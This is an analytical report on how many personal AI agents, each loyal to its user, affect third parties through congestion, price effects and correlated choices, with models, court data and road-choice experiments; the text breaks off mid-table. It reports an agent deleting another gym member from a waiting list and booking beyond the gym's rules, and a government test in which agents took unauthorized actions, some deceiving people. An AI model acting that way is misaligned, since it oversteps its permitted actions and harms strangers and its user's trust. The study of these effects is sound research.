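# Effects on Other People When Many AI Agents Each Serve Their Own User

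## Personal agents and the people they affect

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions on behalf of one user, such as sending a message, booking a table or buying a ticket. It runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in the policy brief *Designing Loyalty* that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent starts from a goal and chooses the steps. A chatbot can draft an itinerary, but an agent can also search the booking sites, compare prices with its record of the user's tastes and budget, and pay with a stored card. Some agents stop for the user's approval before each action, and others carry out the whole job unsupervised.

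A personal agent works for one individual, often with access to that person's passwords and money. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and other companies have built such agents into browsers and apps. People can also set up open-source ones such as OpenClaw, which came out in November 2025 and spread quickly in the United States and China. Firms and public bodies also use agents to draft contracts or decide who qualifies for a benefit, but those agents work for an organization.

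An agent is individually aligned when it faithfully pursues what its own user wants, with no goal set for the group. This is difficult because users can't spell out all their preferences, which Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare to the impossibility of writing a contract that covers every case. The agent may therefore optimize something the user never had in mind. The company behind the agent can also steer it away from what the user wants. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss the example of Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys from competing websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Amazon does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on agent companies, and a draft bill that US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 is a partial step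 toward this.

Suppose every agent is loyal to its user, and diners' agents in a town each reserve tables at three restaurants for Friday night, then cancel two once the user has decided where to eat. No rule forbids this, and it lets the user choose at the last minute. Nobody notices if one diner does it, but if half the town does, the restaurants look full while many of their tables stand empty. Every agent has done what its user wanted, yet some people who wanted to go out eat at home.

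Someone who stays home in this story is a third party, meaning anyone affected by an agent's action who is neither its user nor its provider. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, however foolish the adult's conduct looks. This rule is now known as the harm principle. Holding a spare table for an afternoon seems to be protected conduct, so it is hard to say which diner the rule would let anyone stop. Together, though, these holds leave some people without dinner. This raises the questions of whether the rule can still separate protected conduct from harmful conduct when the harm comes only from many people's actions combined, and what people can do about such harm if it can't.

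### Four kinds of effect on other people

The simplest way an agent can cause a third party a loss is directly, by doing something to one particular person. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a case at a gym, which Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* retells in some detail. A man whom the press called Andrew found booking his classes a chore, so he gave the job to an agent, OpenClaw. It reserved classes months ahead, further than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the customer at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked it to undo this, it replied that it could not add the person back.

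ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, used the case to illustrate goal misalignment. It calls the behavior specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user meant. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure".

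Most of the story comes from Andrew himself, who works for a company that sells AI products, and this made many online commenters suspicious. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, also said that the newest models from the leading companies will usually refuse to do this sort of thing. But Andrew's account isn't the only evidence that agents can behave this way. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which agents took unauthorized actions outside the limits of the test in 19 of 122 test cases. Some of those actions were attempts to deceive real people.

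The gym case is a failure of alignment because Andrew tried to reverse what the agent did. If he had been content to see a stranger lose their place, the agent would have served him faithfully, and the stranger would have been just as badly off. Direct harm can therefore come from an agent that departs from its user's wishes or from one that faithfully serves a ruthless user. In both cases, the gym or a court at least has a single act and a single victim to start from.

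Other losses come from ordinary competition and are matched by someone else's gain. If an agent watches fares all night and buys the last $200 seat on a flight, a traveler who would have bought that seat in the morning pays $260 instead. The agent's user saves the same $60, because without the agent they would have bought later and paid the higher fare. Both people fly either way. Similarly, when agents compare prices so thoroughly that shops have to cut theirs, the shops lose margin and the shoppers keep the money.

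An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Effects that work through prices fit this definition, but economists usually treat these "pecuniary externalities" separately because they transfer money between people without wasting resources. Price effects can also leave strangers better off. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what agents choose and what their users prefer lowers market prices, and consumers can benefit overall even after the losses from their agents' mistakes.

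Agents that shop badly can do wider harm if their errors distort prices, which are useful because they carry information about what people want. According to Hadfield and Koh, the errors cancel out only if each consumer is too small to move the price and the errors are independent and average to zero. If many agents lean toward the same marketplace, or an outsider manipulates their choices, prices can drift away from what people want. Goods are then misallocated, and the loss is no longer only a transfer from one party to another.

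A real loss to third parties differs from a price change because nobody else gains what they lose. For example, an agent looking for a cheap plumber can ask twenty firms for quotes as easily as one. If each firm spends twenty minutes on its quote and one gets the job, the other nineteen have together lost more than six hours, while the user perhaps saves $40. The agent has compared quotes as the user wanted, and the user has done nothing that people would ordinarily call wrong. Before agents, the tedium of writing twenty messages kept the number of requests down, which protected plumbers' time even though nobody had planned it.

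With the plumbers, a single user already does measurable damage. An aggregate effect appears, or becomes serious, only when many people act in the same way. The restaurant town shows this with a little arithmetic. Say it has 400 tables on Friday night and 300 parties who want to eat out, so that everyone fits with 100 tables to spare. Let *p* be the adoption share, which is the fraction of people in a setting who use an agent there. Each party with an agent tries to hold three tables and each party without one books a single table, so the number of tables that people try to book is

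300 × (1 + 2*p*).

This reaches 400 when *p* is one sixth, which is 50 parties. Up to that point, the spare bookings only narrow other diners' choice. If one more party uses an agent, the town runs out of tables. If half the parties use agents, those 150 agents try to hold 450 tables, but the town has only 400. If the agents book first, which they probably will, the other 150 parties find no tables. The agents' users will sit at only 150 of the 400 tables, and the other 250 will stay empty unless the agents release them in time for someone else to use.

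The numbers are invented, and a real restaurant would start asking for deposits well before this point. Still, the example separates how each agent behaves from how many people use one. Between the fiftieth party and the fifty-first, only the share of people using agents changed. The same habit can also have more than one kind of effect. Even the first request for a quote takes a plumber twenty minutes, and if enough requests arrive, plumbers may stop answering strangers, which hurts customers who never used an agent.

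Better alignment to the user would have spared the customer at the gym, but it would not help the traveler, the plumbers or the diners without a table, because in those cases the agents were already doing what their users wanted. It might make matters worse, since an agent that tries harder for its user will hold four tables or write to forty plumbers. Things also may not settle down as they did when people ran their own errands. Hadfield and Koh note that even slight differences between human and agent behavior can grow large in equilibrium, a state in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. If holding three tables is the best response when everyone else holds three, everyone ends up doing it, including people who would have preferred the old arrangement.

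### How widely people used personal agents in late 2026

These effects depend on people using agents, and in the autumn of 2026 agents were making very few purchases wherever anyone counted. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) collected the figures that executives gave analysts on earnings calls. In the week of Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of 320 million rides and deliveries combined, or about one in 635,000. DoorDash's chief executive put its total at "maybe several hundred orders" since agents began ordering there. Airbnb, which takes nearly half a million bookings a day, described the agents' share as non-material.

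Part of the explanation is that the agents are new. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots only launched in September, and CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* described a third product that in October was open only to paying subscribers on a waiting list. Uber's chief executive also pointed out that the median customer orders a ride in 50 seconds and a meal in 90, so an agent can save little time. Airbnb's chief executive said that 80% of travelers like researching their trips. A marketing director at the software company Talkdesk told Osmonbekov that shoppers don't yet trust agents with their card details. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are all developing their own AI tools and would presumably prefer that customers use those, so they have some reason to play down outside agents. But the numbers are so small that they would still be small after correcting for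 a large undercount.

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday, while agents placed about one retail order in 6,150. That rate is roughly a hundred times Uber's but still less than 0.02%.

On the other side, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over the 45 days after Muse, its rival Instinct and similar products came out. Cheq sells a service for verifying shopping agents, so it benefits when retailers worry about them. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but a hundredfold rise is hard to interpret without the starting point (one visit in a million would become one in ten thousand), and agents still made up a small fraction of traffic afterwards.

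Both sets of figures can be true, because agents seem to look at far more than they buy. In October, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages, according to data from HUMAN, another security vendor, reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). However, Microsoft's website analytics tool Clarity logged a checkout in about 25% of agent sessions, against 15% of human ones. Rijo (2026) notes in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* that it is unclear whether the agent or the person pressed the button. If people often make the last click themselves, counting only the orders agents placed will miss much of what agents did.

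Counting orders also misses purchases that an AI influenced but a person made. A shopper who asks an AI which television to buy and then orders it by hand adds nothing to the agents' share of orders, and more than half of Black Friday shoppers did something close to this. Order counts also don't show that most agent traffic to shops comes from very few companies. In HUMAN's data for October, Muse alone sent 59% of agent requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%.

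Agents may catch on first in chores that take much longer than 50 seconds, rather than in ordering rides and takeaway dinners. In November, CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* described consumers who say that the technology simplifies their lives and saves them money. These are the impressions of people who like the product, so they suggest where agents could catch on but don't show how common they are. Tedium used to hold the numbers down for these longer chores, as it did for the plumbers.

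A national average can hide a high adoption share in one small setting. Agents account for one in 6,150 American retail orders, far below the one-sixth share at which the imaginary town ran out of tables. But if a popular gym class has a waiting list of twelve, two people using agents are enough to reach that share.

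## Congestion in inboxes, bookings and marketplaces

Places in a gym class, hours in a plumber's working day and tables in a town's restaurants are all limited, so each person who takes one leaves fewer for everyone else. Congestion is the loss that users of a limited resource cause one another by using it. Game theorists model it as a congestion game, in which each player chooses among several resources, such as roads or inboxes, and the loss from using a resource depends only on how many players use it. The theory, which is much older than AI agents, explains why people overuse such resources and how much they lose by it.

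### What one more user costs the others

Suppose *n* people use a resource and each of them bears a cost *c*(*n*), which rises with the number of users. Together they bear *n* · *c*(*n*). If one more person joins, the total grows by about

*c*(*n*) + *n* · *c*′(*n*),

where *c*′(*n*) is the amount by which one more user raises the cost for each person. The newcomer pays the first term. The other *n* people pay the second, which is the external cost, and the newcomer has no reason to take it into account.

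If each caller to a telephone helpline adds six seconds to everyone's wait, for example, 100 callers will each wait ten minutes. One more caller also waits about ten minutes, and adds six seconds to the waits of 100 other people, which is another ten minutes in total. Someone willing to wait twelve minutes will therefore call, even though the call adds about twenty minutes of waiting altogether.

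A standard example of how much waste this causes goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers on it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers use it and an hour if they all do. Since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, everyone takes it and spends an hour driving. This is an equilibrium because no driver can save time by switching.

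A planner who could assign drivers to roads would minimize the average time, which is

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1.

This is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still take an hour, as in the equilibrium, and the other half now take 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off. But this split would not last if drivers chose their own roads, since anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by moving to the narrow one.

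The price of anarchy is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total (if there are several equilibria, it uses the worst). Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3, so drivers who choose their own routes spend a third more time traveling in total than necessary. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio on any road network where each road's travel time rises in a straight line with traffic.

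Assuming that delay rises in a straight line understates the problem for most things that agents book. A restaurant can seat people normally until its last table is taken, and then it can't seat anyone. If the narrow road behaves more like this and takes *x*¹⁰ hours, the drive takes almost no time at half capacity and slows sharply only when nearly everybody is on the road. At equilibrium, everyone still takes an hour. But a planner could reduce the average to about 17 minutes by keeping just 21% of drivers off the narrow road, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

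Route-finding apps are an early, simple kind of personal agent. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) point out that heavy use of apps such as Waze can worsen congestion for all drivers, including those who don't use the apps. Pigou's roads show one way this can happen. If half the drivers take the wide road out of habit, the average trip takes 45 minutes. If an app then correctly tells those drivers that the narrow road is faster, they switch until everyone is on it. Every trip now takes an hour, which is twice as long as before for the drivers who were already on the narrow road and no shorter for those who switched.

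An app can also shorten everyone's trip, for instance by sending drivers around an accident they hadn't heard about. Kulynych and colleagues use the traffic example to make a narrower point about how computer scientists evaluate algorithms. A developer can check that a system treats all its users fairly and still miss the harm to people who don't use it, because the developer never considered their interests.

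### An inbox with a hundred users

A driver can only be on one road at a time, but an agent can send as many messages as its user will pay for. Suppose a plumber can answer 100 messages a day and 100 users send one each, so everyone gets a reply. Then one user's agent starts sending five messages, perhaps asking about five different dates. The plumber now gets 104 messages and answers 100 of them at random. The user with the agent can expect 5 × 100/104 ≈ 4.8 replies, and each of the other 99 can expect 0.96. The first user gains 3.8 replies at the expense of the others, who each lose so little that they probably won't notice.

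If the other 99 users get agents too and send five messages each, 500 messages arrive and the plumber still answers 100. Each user again gets one reply on average, but now sends five messages to get it. No user gains by cutting back alone, because one who returns to sending a single message can expect only 0.2 replies.

Senders also have no particular reason to stop at five messages. When everyone sends *m* messages, one extra message brings its sender about 1/*m* of a reply. People keep adding messages until that gain no longer justifies the effort of sending another. If a message used to take nearly as much effort as a reply was worth, people sent one. If agents cut that effort to a tenth, people will send about ten, and each reply will take ten messages when one would be enough.

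So far we have assumed that the plumber can send 100 replies however many messages come in, but reading takes time too. Suppose skimming a message takes one minute and answering it takes another four, so that 100 messages fill a day of 500 minutes. If 500 messages arrive and the plumber skims them all before deciding which to answer, skimming takes the whole day and nobody gets a reply. A sensible plumber would stop reading long before this, or use software to sort the messages. But if providers don't adapt, users can end up much worse off than when everyone wrote their own messages.

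### A simulated market in which everyone has an agent

*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a Strange Loop Canon blog essay, describes a simulation that produced a collapse of this kind. Simulated customers look for contractors. Each customer has six hidden weights, which add up to one and represent how much the customer cares about six attributes of a contractor. A match's score is the weighted sum of the contractor's values on those attributes, minus the search cost. A match forms only if it is good enough for both sides. Some jobs, such as mounting a television, are easy to describe on a form, while others, such as repairing a historic staircase, are hard.

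In the first experiments, customers described what they wanted either by filling in a standard form or by writing freely, with a language model interpreting the text. The platform then either let customers message providers one after another or assigned matches centrally. Free text consistently led to better matches, mostly because the model got more out of messy descriptions than simple rules could. Follow-up questions added little. Central matching worked better than having customers search for providers when each message took enough attention, because it needs fewer messages.

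A Strange Loop Canon essay also examines what happens when customers have their own agents write to providers. At full adoption, providers received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. The essay summarizes this as "If everyone has an AI agent, it's almost like nobody does." If the 88% loss is measured against a market without agents, the outcome is much worse than if nobody had one.

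Five times the requests can't produce these numbers alone. If providers had kept answering as many messages as before, the response rate would have fallen from 48% to just under 10%. At 2%, they sent only about a fifth of the original number of replies. So a full inbox in this simulation must also make providers answer fewer messages in total, like the plumber who spends all day skimming. The essay attributes this to the computing power needed to respond to so many agents, but its description of the design doesn't specify how much a provider can handle or why the number of replies should fall so far. Much of the 88% depends on that drop in replies.

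The result also depends on senders not being charged for the attention they use and on the platform not limiting them. In a real market, a platform whose response rate was falling toward 2% would probably cap messages, providers would buy more capacity or filter their mail, and customers would have reason to leave. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that a market without limits can break down than it is that any actual market will lose 88% of its value.

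Strange Loop Canon then gave the agents money and let them use prices to show how much they wanted a match. This recovered most of the lost welfare and cleared the congestion. Prices help because without them, every customer may have to talk to every provider, so the number of conversations grows with the square of the number of participants. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 providers, that is a million possible conversations. If everyone can compare a price with what a match is worth to them, the work grows only in proportion to the number of participants. It is less clear whether fees would work as well among real people, whose budgets differ.

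### Cheaper search and its side effects

Economists who study agents expect them to bring both better matches and congestion. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who used these costs to explain why firms exist. Much of the cost is human labor, and agents can do much of that labor for almost nothing. They can also keep trying after repeated failures and take on jobs that people would never have bothered with.

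This should help buyers find better products, reduce the advantage of firms that profit from confusing contracts, and teach producers more about what people want. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents can bargain for longer than people can, since running them costs so little. An agent could start negotiating for a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and hold many such negotiations at once. This is convenient for the tenant, but a landlord who used to hear from a few serious applicants might have to deal with many agents a year and a half ahead.

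Shahidi and colleagues accept that adopting an agent can be rational for each person and still lead to a poor result for everyone. Their main example is the job market. If AI lets people send applications with tailored cover letters with almost no effort, employers may receive so many that screening costs more and picking the right candidate becomes harder. This also hurts good applicants, including those who wrote their own letters. In their September 2025 draft, they claimed that easier applications had already led to "excessive congestion in the labor market", and cited a New York Times article about employers who were receiving AI-written résumés in bulk. In the later version, they say only that a flood of applications may happen. That wording seems safer, since employers' complaints don't show how much worse their hiring has become.

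Hadfield and Koh leave open whether congestion could wipe out the gains from easier search. They distinguish searching on a platform, where AI stand-ins for people can compare each other using almost no resources, from searching in the outside world, where agents have no such structure. The distinction matters because comparing profiles in a database takes only computing time, while messaging the people behind them takes up their attention. A dating site could let agents look through a million profiles but limit each user to five messages a day.

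*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, gives some idea of what users could gain. Agents running on several of the leading commercial models of the time made better choices than two simple rules: picking at random among the businesses with the right items on the menu, or picking the cheapest of them. This was true even when the agents had to find businesses through an imperfect keyword search, and they did better still when the search gave them the three best matches. These results measure how well agents choose for their users, so they don't rule out congestion when many users want the same business.

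Congestion was a problem in marketplaces before AI agents began acting for people. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper about freight markets that run on language models, traces the idea to Alvin Roth, a Nobel laureate who designs markets. In 2008 Roth listed congestion among three failures that a marketplace has to manage. The paper also cites a 2021 result that congestion from applications destroys welfare on matching platforms and that limiting or redirecting applications restores it.

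### Counts from courts and government offices

Some of the best data on this comes from the US federal courts, which record every case. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases from 2005 to 2026, excluding those involving prisoners. People representing themselves accounted for a steady 11% of cases for years, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise, from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards.

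eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives the numbers of new lawsuits behind these percentages:

| Period | New federal lawsuits by people without a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2005 to 2022 | about 23,000 a year |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |
| 2026, as of May | 29,323 |

The rise in filings by people without lawyers is more certain than its cause. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused it. A critic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* suggests that growing consumer debt and defaults could also be driving people into court. These filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession, when AI can't have been the reason.

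This is a reasonable alternative, but the 2025 figure is about 80% above the old average, so economic trouble would need to have a far larger effect now than it did then. Shah and Levy also found that the increase came in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, with no such increase in more complex ones, as one would expect if people were using AI to write their filings. AI is probably responsible for a good part of the rise, though nobody has established how much.

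Some of the people bringing the extra cases presumably had good claims but couldn't afford a lawyer, so being able to sue at all is a large benefit to them. A full accounting would weigh that benefit against the time judges and defendants spend on these cases and any delay for other people waiting to be heard.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for similar surges in 12 countries. They started with 2,288 public services and kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 countries. Government officials made the attribution in 58 of them. Some German social courts, for example, blame AI-written claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

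Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, with both changes in half the cases. Some letters to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The formula for the helpline counts only the number of callers, but one hour-long call holds up the queue as much as several short ones. Limiting the number of requests would do little to reduce delays caused by long ones.

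Schmitz and colleagues state that their data can't support causal or quantitative claims. Officials may blame AI for surges with other causes, and in some services the numbers started rising before ChatGPT came out. But the collection leaves out any surge that nobody publicly linked to AI, so it may well miss cases. Some of the effect is very likely real, because officials in so many countries and kinds of service are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate.

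Almost none of this involves personal agents. In 87% of the cases, language models produced sophisticated legal text cheaply, and people generally handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. An older example suggests how demand might respond if they start to. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, the number of reports rose by 33%, even though people still had to notice problems such as potholes and open the app.

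### Reports from inboxes and restaurants

The evidence on personal agents is mostly anecdotal. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes emails that agents send to the technology news site 404 Media. In one, an agent called Kudzu, running on someone's laptop, disagreed with an article on the site. Kudzu wrote that its creator had told it to earn money, spent $147.17 on computing, and got nothing back. Another email offered to check which AI crawlers the site was blocking, for $399. Koebler writes that there have been many such emails in recent weeks but doesn't give a number.

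In *AI is going to become very, very annoying*, Muir (2026) reports getting 20 to 30 emails a day since about the end of September from iLands, a service whose agents offer to write a story or do some research for a few dollars. The iLands home page advertised 70,000 active agents and more than 1.6 million emails and posts after only a few weeks. This is the company's own count, and it combines private emails with public posts. If it is accurate, each agent sent an average of about 23 messages, which is a small number for any one owner to be responsible for, but about as many as Muir gets in a day.

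Muir argues that agents shift the effort of an email from the writer to the recipient, which fits the plumber's inbox well. But Muir and Koebler both write about technology for a living, so they are among the first people an agent looking for publicity or customers would contact. Other people may later have the same experience, but these two cases can't show how much agent mail most people receive now.

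The web services company Cloudflare estimates that AI bots now make up over half of all web traffic, according to ADM+S, an Australian research center. Most of these bots are crawlers, which automatically collect content from websites, and only some are agents working under a person's direct supervision. Crawlers cost website owners money, and Cloudflare has introduced a way to charge them for each visit. Shahidi and colleagues see this as an application of Pigou's idea that people should pay for the costs they impose on others.

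The most vivid accounts of congestion come from restaurants. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco as soon as reservations opened on the booking site OpenTable. Every attempt failed, and a month of tables was gone within about 90 seconds. Barmann doubted that only people had been clicking. That may be right, but the restaurant had been closed for a long time, and a crowd of curious locals could also have filled the calendar quickly. Businesses were already using bots to grab tables before personal agents became common. New York regulated such services in 2024, and Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, asks whether the new AI apps comply.

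Barmann reports that Amanda Signorelli, a co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, told the food site Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and contain the most errors, such as a table for five when two people are coming. If she is right, agents are wasting capacity as well as competing for it, because nobody else can use the three empty seats. Restaurants that charge a fee to discourage cancellations sometimes get a long, lawyerly email in response. Signorelli's claim is one owner's impression, but booking platforms could check it by comparing cancellation rates for agents and people where they can tell them apart.

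The complaints spread to Britain when Meta launched Muse there in November. *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that restaurants are struggling to manage automated requests, and *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the booking platform Resy has banned bots altogether. Some owners are going back to the telephone. Dave Strauss, a co-owner of the French restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself from 11 every morning, which ought to favor diners who care enough to call. But one recent caller sounded human but slightly off. When Strauss asked whether it was a bot, it replied that it was "an AI booking process", and he told it never to call again.

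## Agents that choose alike

A restaurant with 25 tables can seat 50 parties over two nights if half come each night. People often spread out roughly this way without planning to, because their habits and schedules differ, but agents built on the same model might not. If 50 agents read the same reviews and weather forecast and all choose Tuesday, 25 parties get no table and the restaurant is empty on Wednesday. The loss comes from correlated choices, not from higher demand or a shortage of tables. Choices tend to coincide when the agents share a model, a message or a method.

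Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Shopping agents may already be close to this, since Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN recorded in October.

Copies of a model give unusually similar answers. In November 2025, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 Americans to name a city, a color, a flower and nine other things (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). When nothing depended on the answer, two people agreed 14% of the time and two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time. Other subjects had to give an answer that differed from their partner's, and agreement was then 4% among people and 27% among copies. In their written reasoning, the models often recognized that they should pick something obscure, but that doesn't help much if every copy picks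 the same obscure answer. The models varied a lot. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed only 12% of the time, while copies of the small model Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time.

### How correlation changes demand

Count an agent's choice as 1 if it uses a resource and 0 if it stays away. If it uses the resource with probability *p*, the variance of that choice is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of total demand from *N* agents is the sum of these *N* variances plus a covariance for every pair of agents, which measures how far their choices move together. There are *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, and each equals *ρ* · *p*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between any two choices. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, write the total as

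*N* · *p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 50 agents and *p* = 0.5, average demand is 25 at any correlation. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is √12.5, or about 3.5, and demand stays between 18 and 32 on about 97% of days. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the standard deviation to 11.6. At a correlation of 1, either all 50 agents turn up or none do, and the standard deviation is 25.

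Adding agents smooths demand only if they choose independently. With 50 independent agents, the standard deviation of demand is about 14% of the average, and with 5,000 it is about 1.4%. If the agents' choices have a correlation of 0.2, it is about 45% with either number of agents. A business that relies on having many customers to keep demand steady would therefore get little benefit from adding more if their agents choose alike.

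Correlation can also be slightly negative. At *ρ* = −1/49, the variance for 50 agents is zero, so exactly 25 of them turn up every time. Assigning half of the agents to each night has this effect.

Agents' choices can be correlated even if the agents don't communicate. Suppose a shared forecast gives every agent a 90% chance of going out on half of all days and a 10% chance on the others. Even if the agents decide independently on any given day, the correlation between two agents' choices over many days is 0.64, and the standard deviation of demand is about 20.

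### Fifty drivers and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested what a shared message does to a population of identical agents. In their game, commuters choose each morning between two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* commuters take a road, the trip on it takes

20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes.

The trip takes 60 minutes if drivers split evenly between the two roads and 100 minutes if they all take the same one. When a share *s* of drivers takes one of the roads, the average trip is 60 + 160(*s* − ½)² minutes. Together with the variance formula, this gives the expected trip time for any correlation between drivers' choices. Fifty drivers who toss independent coins average 60.8 minutes. With a correlation of 0.2 they would average 68.6 minutes, and with a correlation of 1, 100 minutes.

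In the main experiment, each of 50 drivers was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. An agent saw the rules, its own roads and travel times from the past five days, and that morning's traffic broadcast. Every prompt also asked it to consider how other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts, running each one ten times for 60 rounds:

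| Morning broadcast | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 4% | 95 minutes |

With the tip alone, the agents split almost as well as if each had tossed a coin. Adding the one-sentence warning raised the average trip from 64 to 95 minutes. The agents avoided the road they had been warned would fill up, so it never did, and about 96% of them took the other one. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to round 100, none of the runs recovered.

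This jam is not an equilibrium. Suppose 47 drivers are on the crowded road and three are on the other. The crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. Any one of the 47 who switches alone becomes the fourth driver on the other road and takes 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, which saves about 69 minutes. The even split is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches roads takes 61.6 minutes instead of 60.

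Drivers on Pigou's roads crowded the narrow road because none of them could do better elsewhere. These agents were failing their own users as well as one another, so the jam is partly a failure of the individual agent. An agent that got the 26-minute trip almost always went back to the crowded road the next morning.

Making agents notice the 69-minute saving would help a single copy, but if all 47 copies noticed it on the same morning, they would all switch and the jam would move to the other road. Almost the same thing happened when there was no broadcast. Agents with slow trips switched roads while most of the others stayed put, so nearly everyone was soon on the same road. From then on, almost all of them switched roads every morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes.

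The agents also followed whatever message was current. In some runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the plain travel times in round 31. Between 86% and 98% of the agents changed roads that round, and the jam moved with them. It then eased, and trips soon took 67 to 74 minutes.

Warning some of the driving agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of the unwarned agents that see travel times take the emptier road, while almost no warned agents do, so warning roughly three in ten splits the group about evenly between the two roads. A broadcaster could therefore send different messages to different agents, but it would have to know how each model reacts.

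The size of the effect depends a lot on the model. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents off the recommended road, but it added only about three and five minutes, respectively, to their average trips. Those agents were already avoiding the road when they had only the tip, so the warning changed less. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini cut the average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75, which suggests that more reasoning helps. But agents using GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default reasoning setting jammed one road under the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes. Every prompt asked the agents to think about how other drivers would react, so they may also have second-guessed more than they would with an ordinary navigation request.

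### Who pays when people share the road

People did better than the agents at the same game. Ezaki and colleagues put 240 people in twelve rooms of 20 and paid a bonus for shorter trips. The average trip took 62 minutes whether people saw travel times or the tip with the warning, the same average that independent coin tosses would give. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. The exact size of the gap means little, because the people and the agents played at different times and only the people had money at stake. But these differences probably don't explain a gap this large.

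Some human participants consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, and the two groups roughly balanced. When given the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

Another 240 people then played in rooms that also contained 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents, all with the warning. They knew that some players were AI but not how many.

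| Agents among 20 drivers | Average trip, whole room | People's average | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
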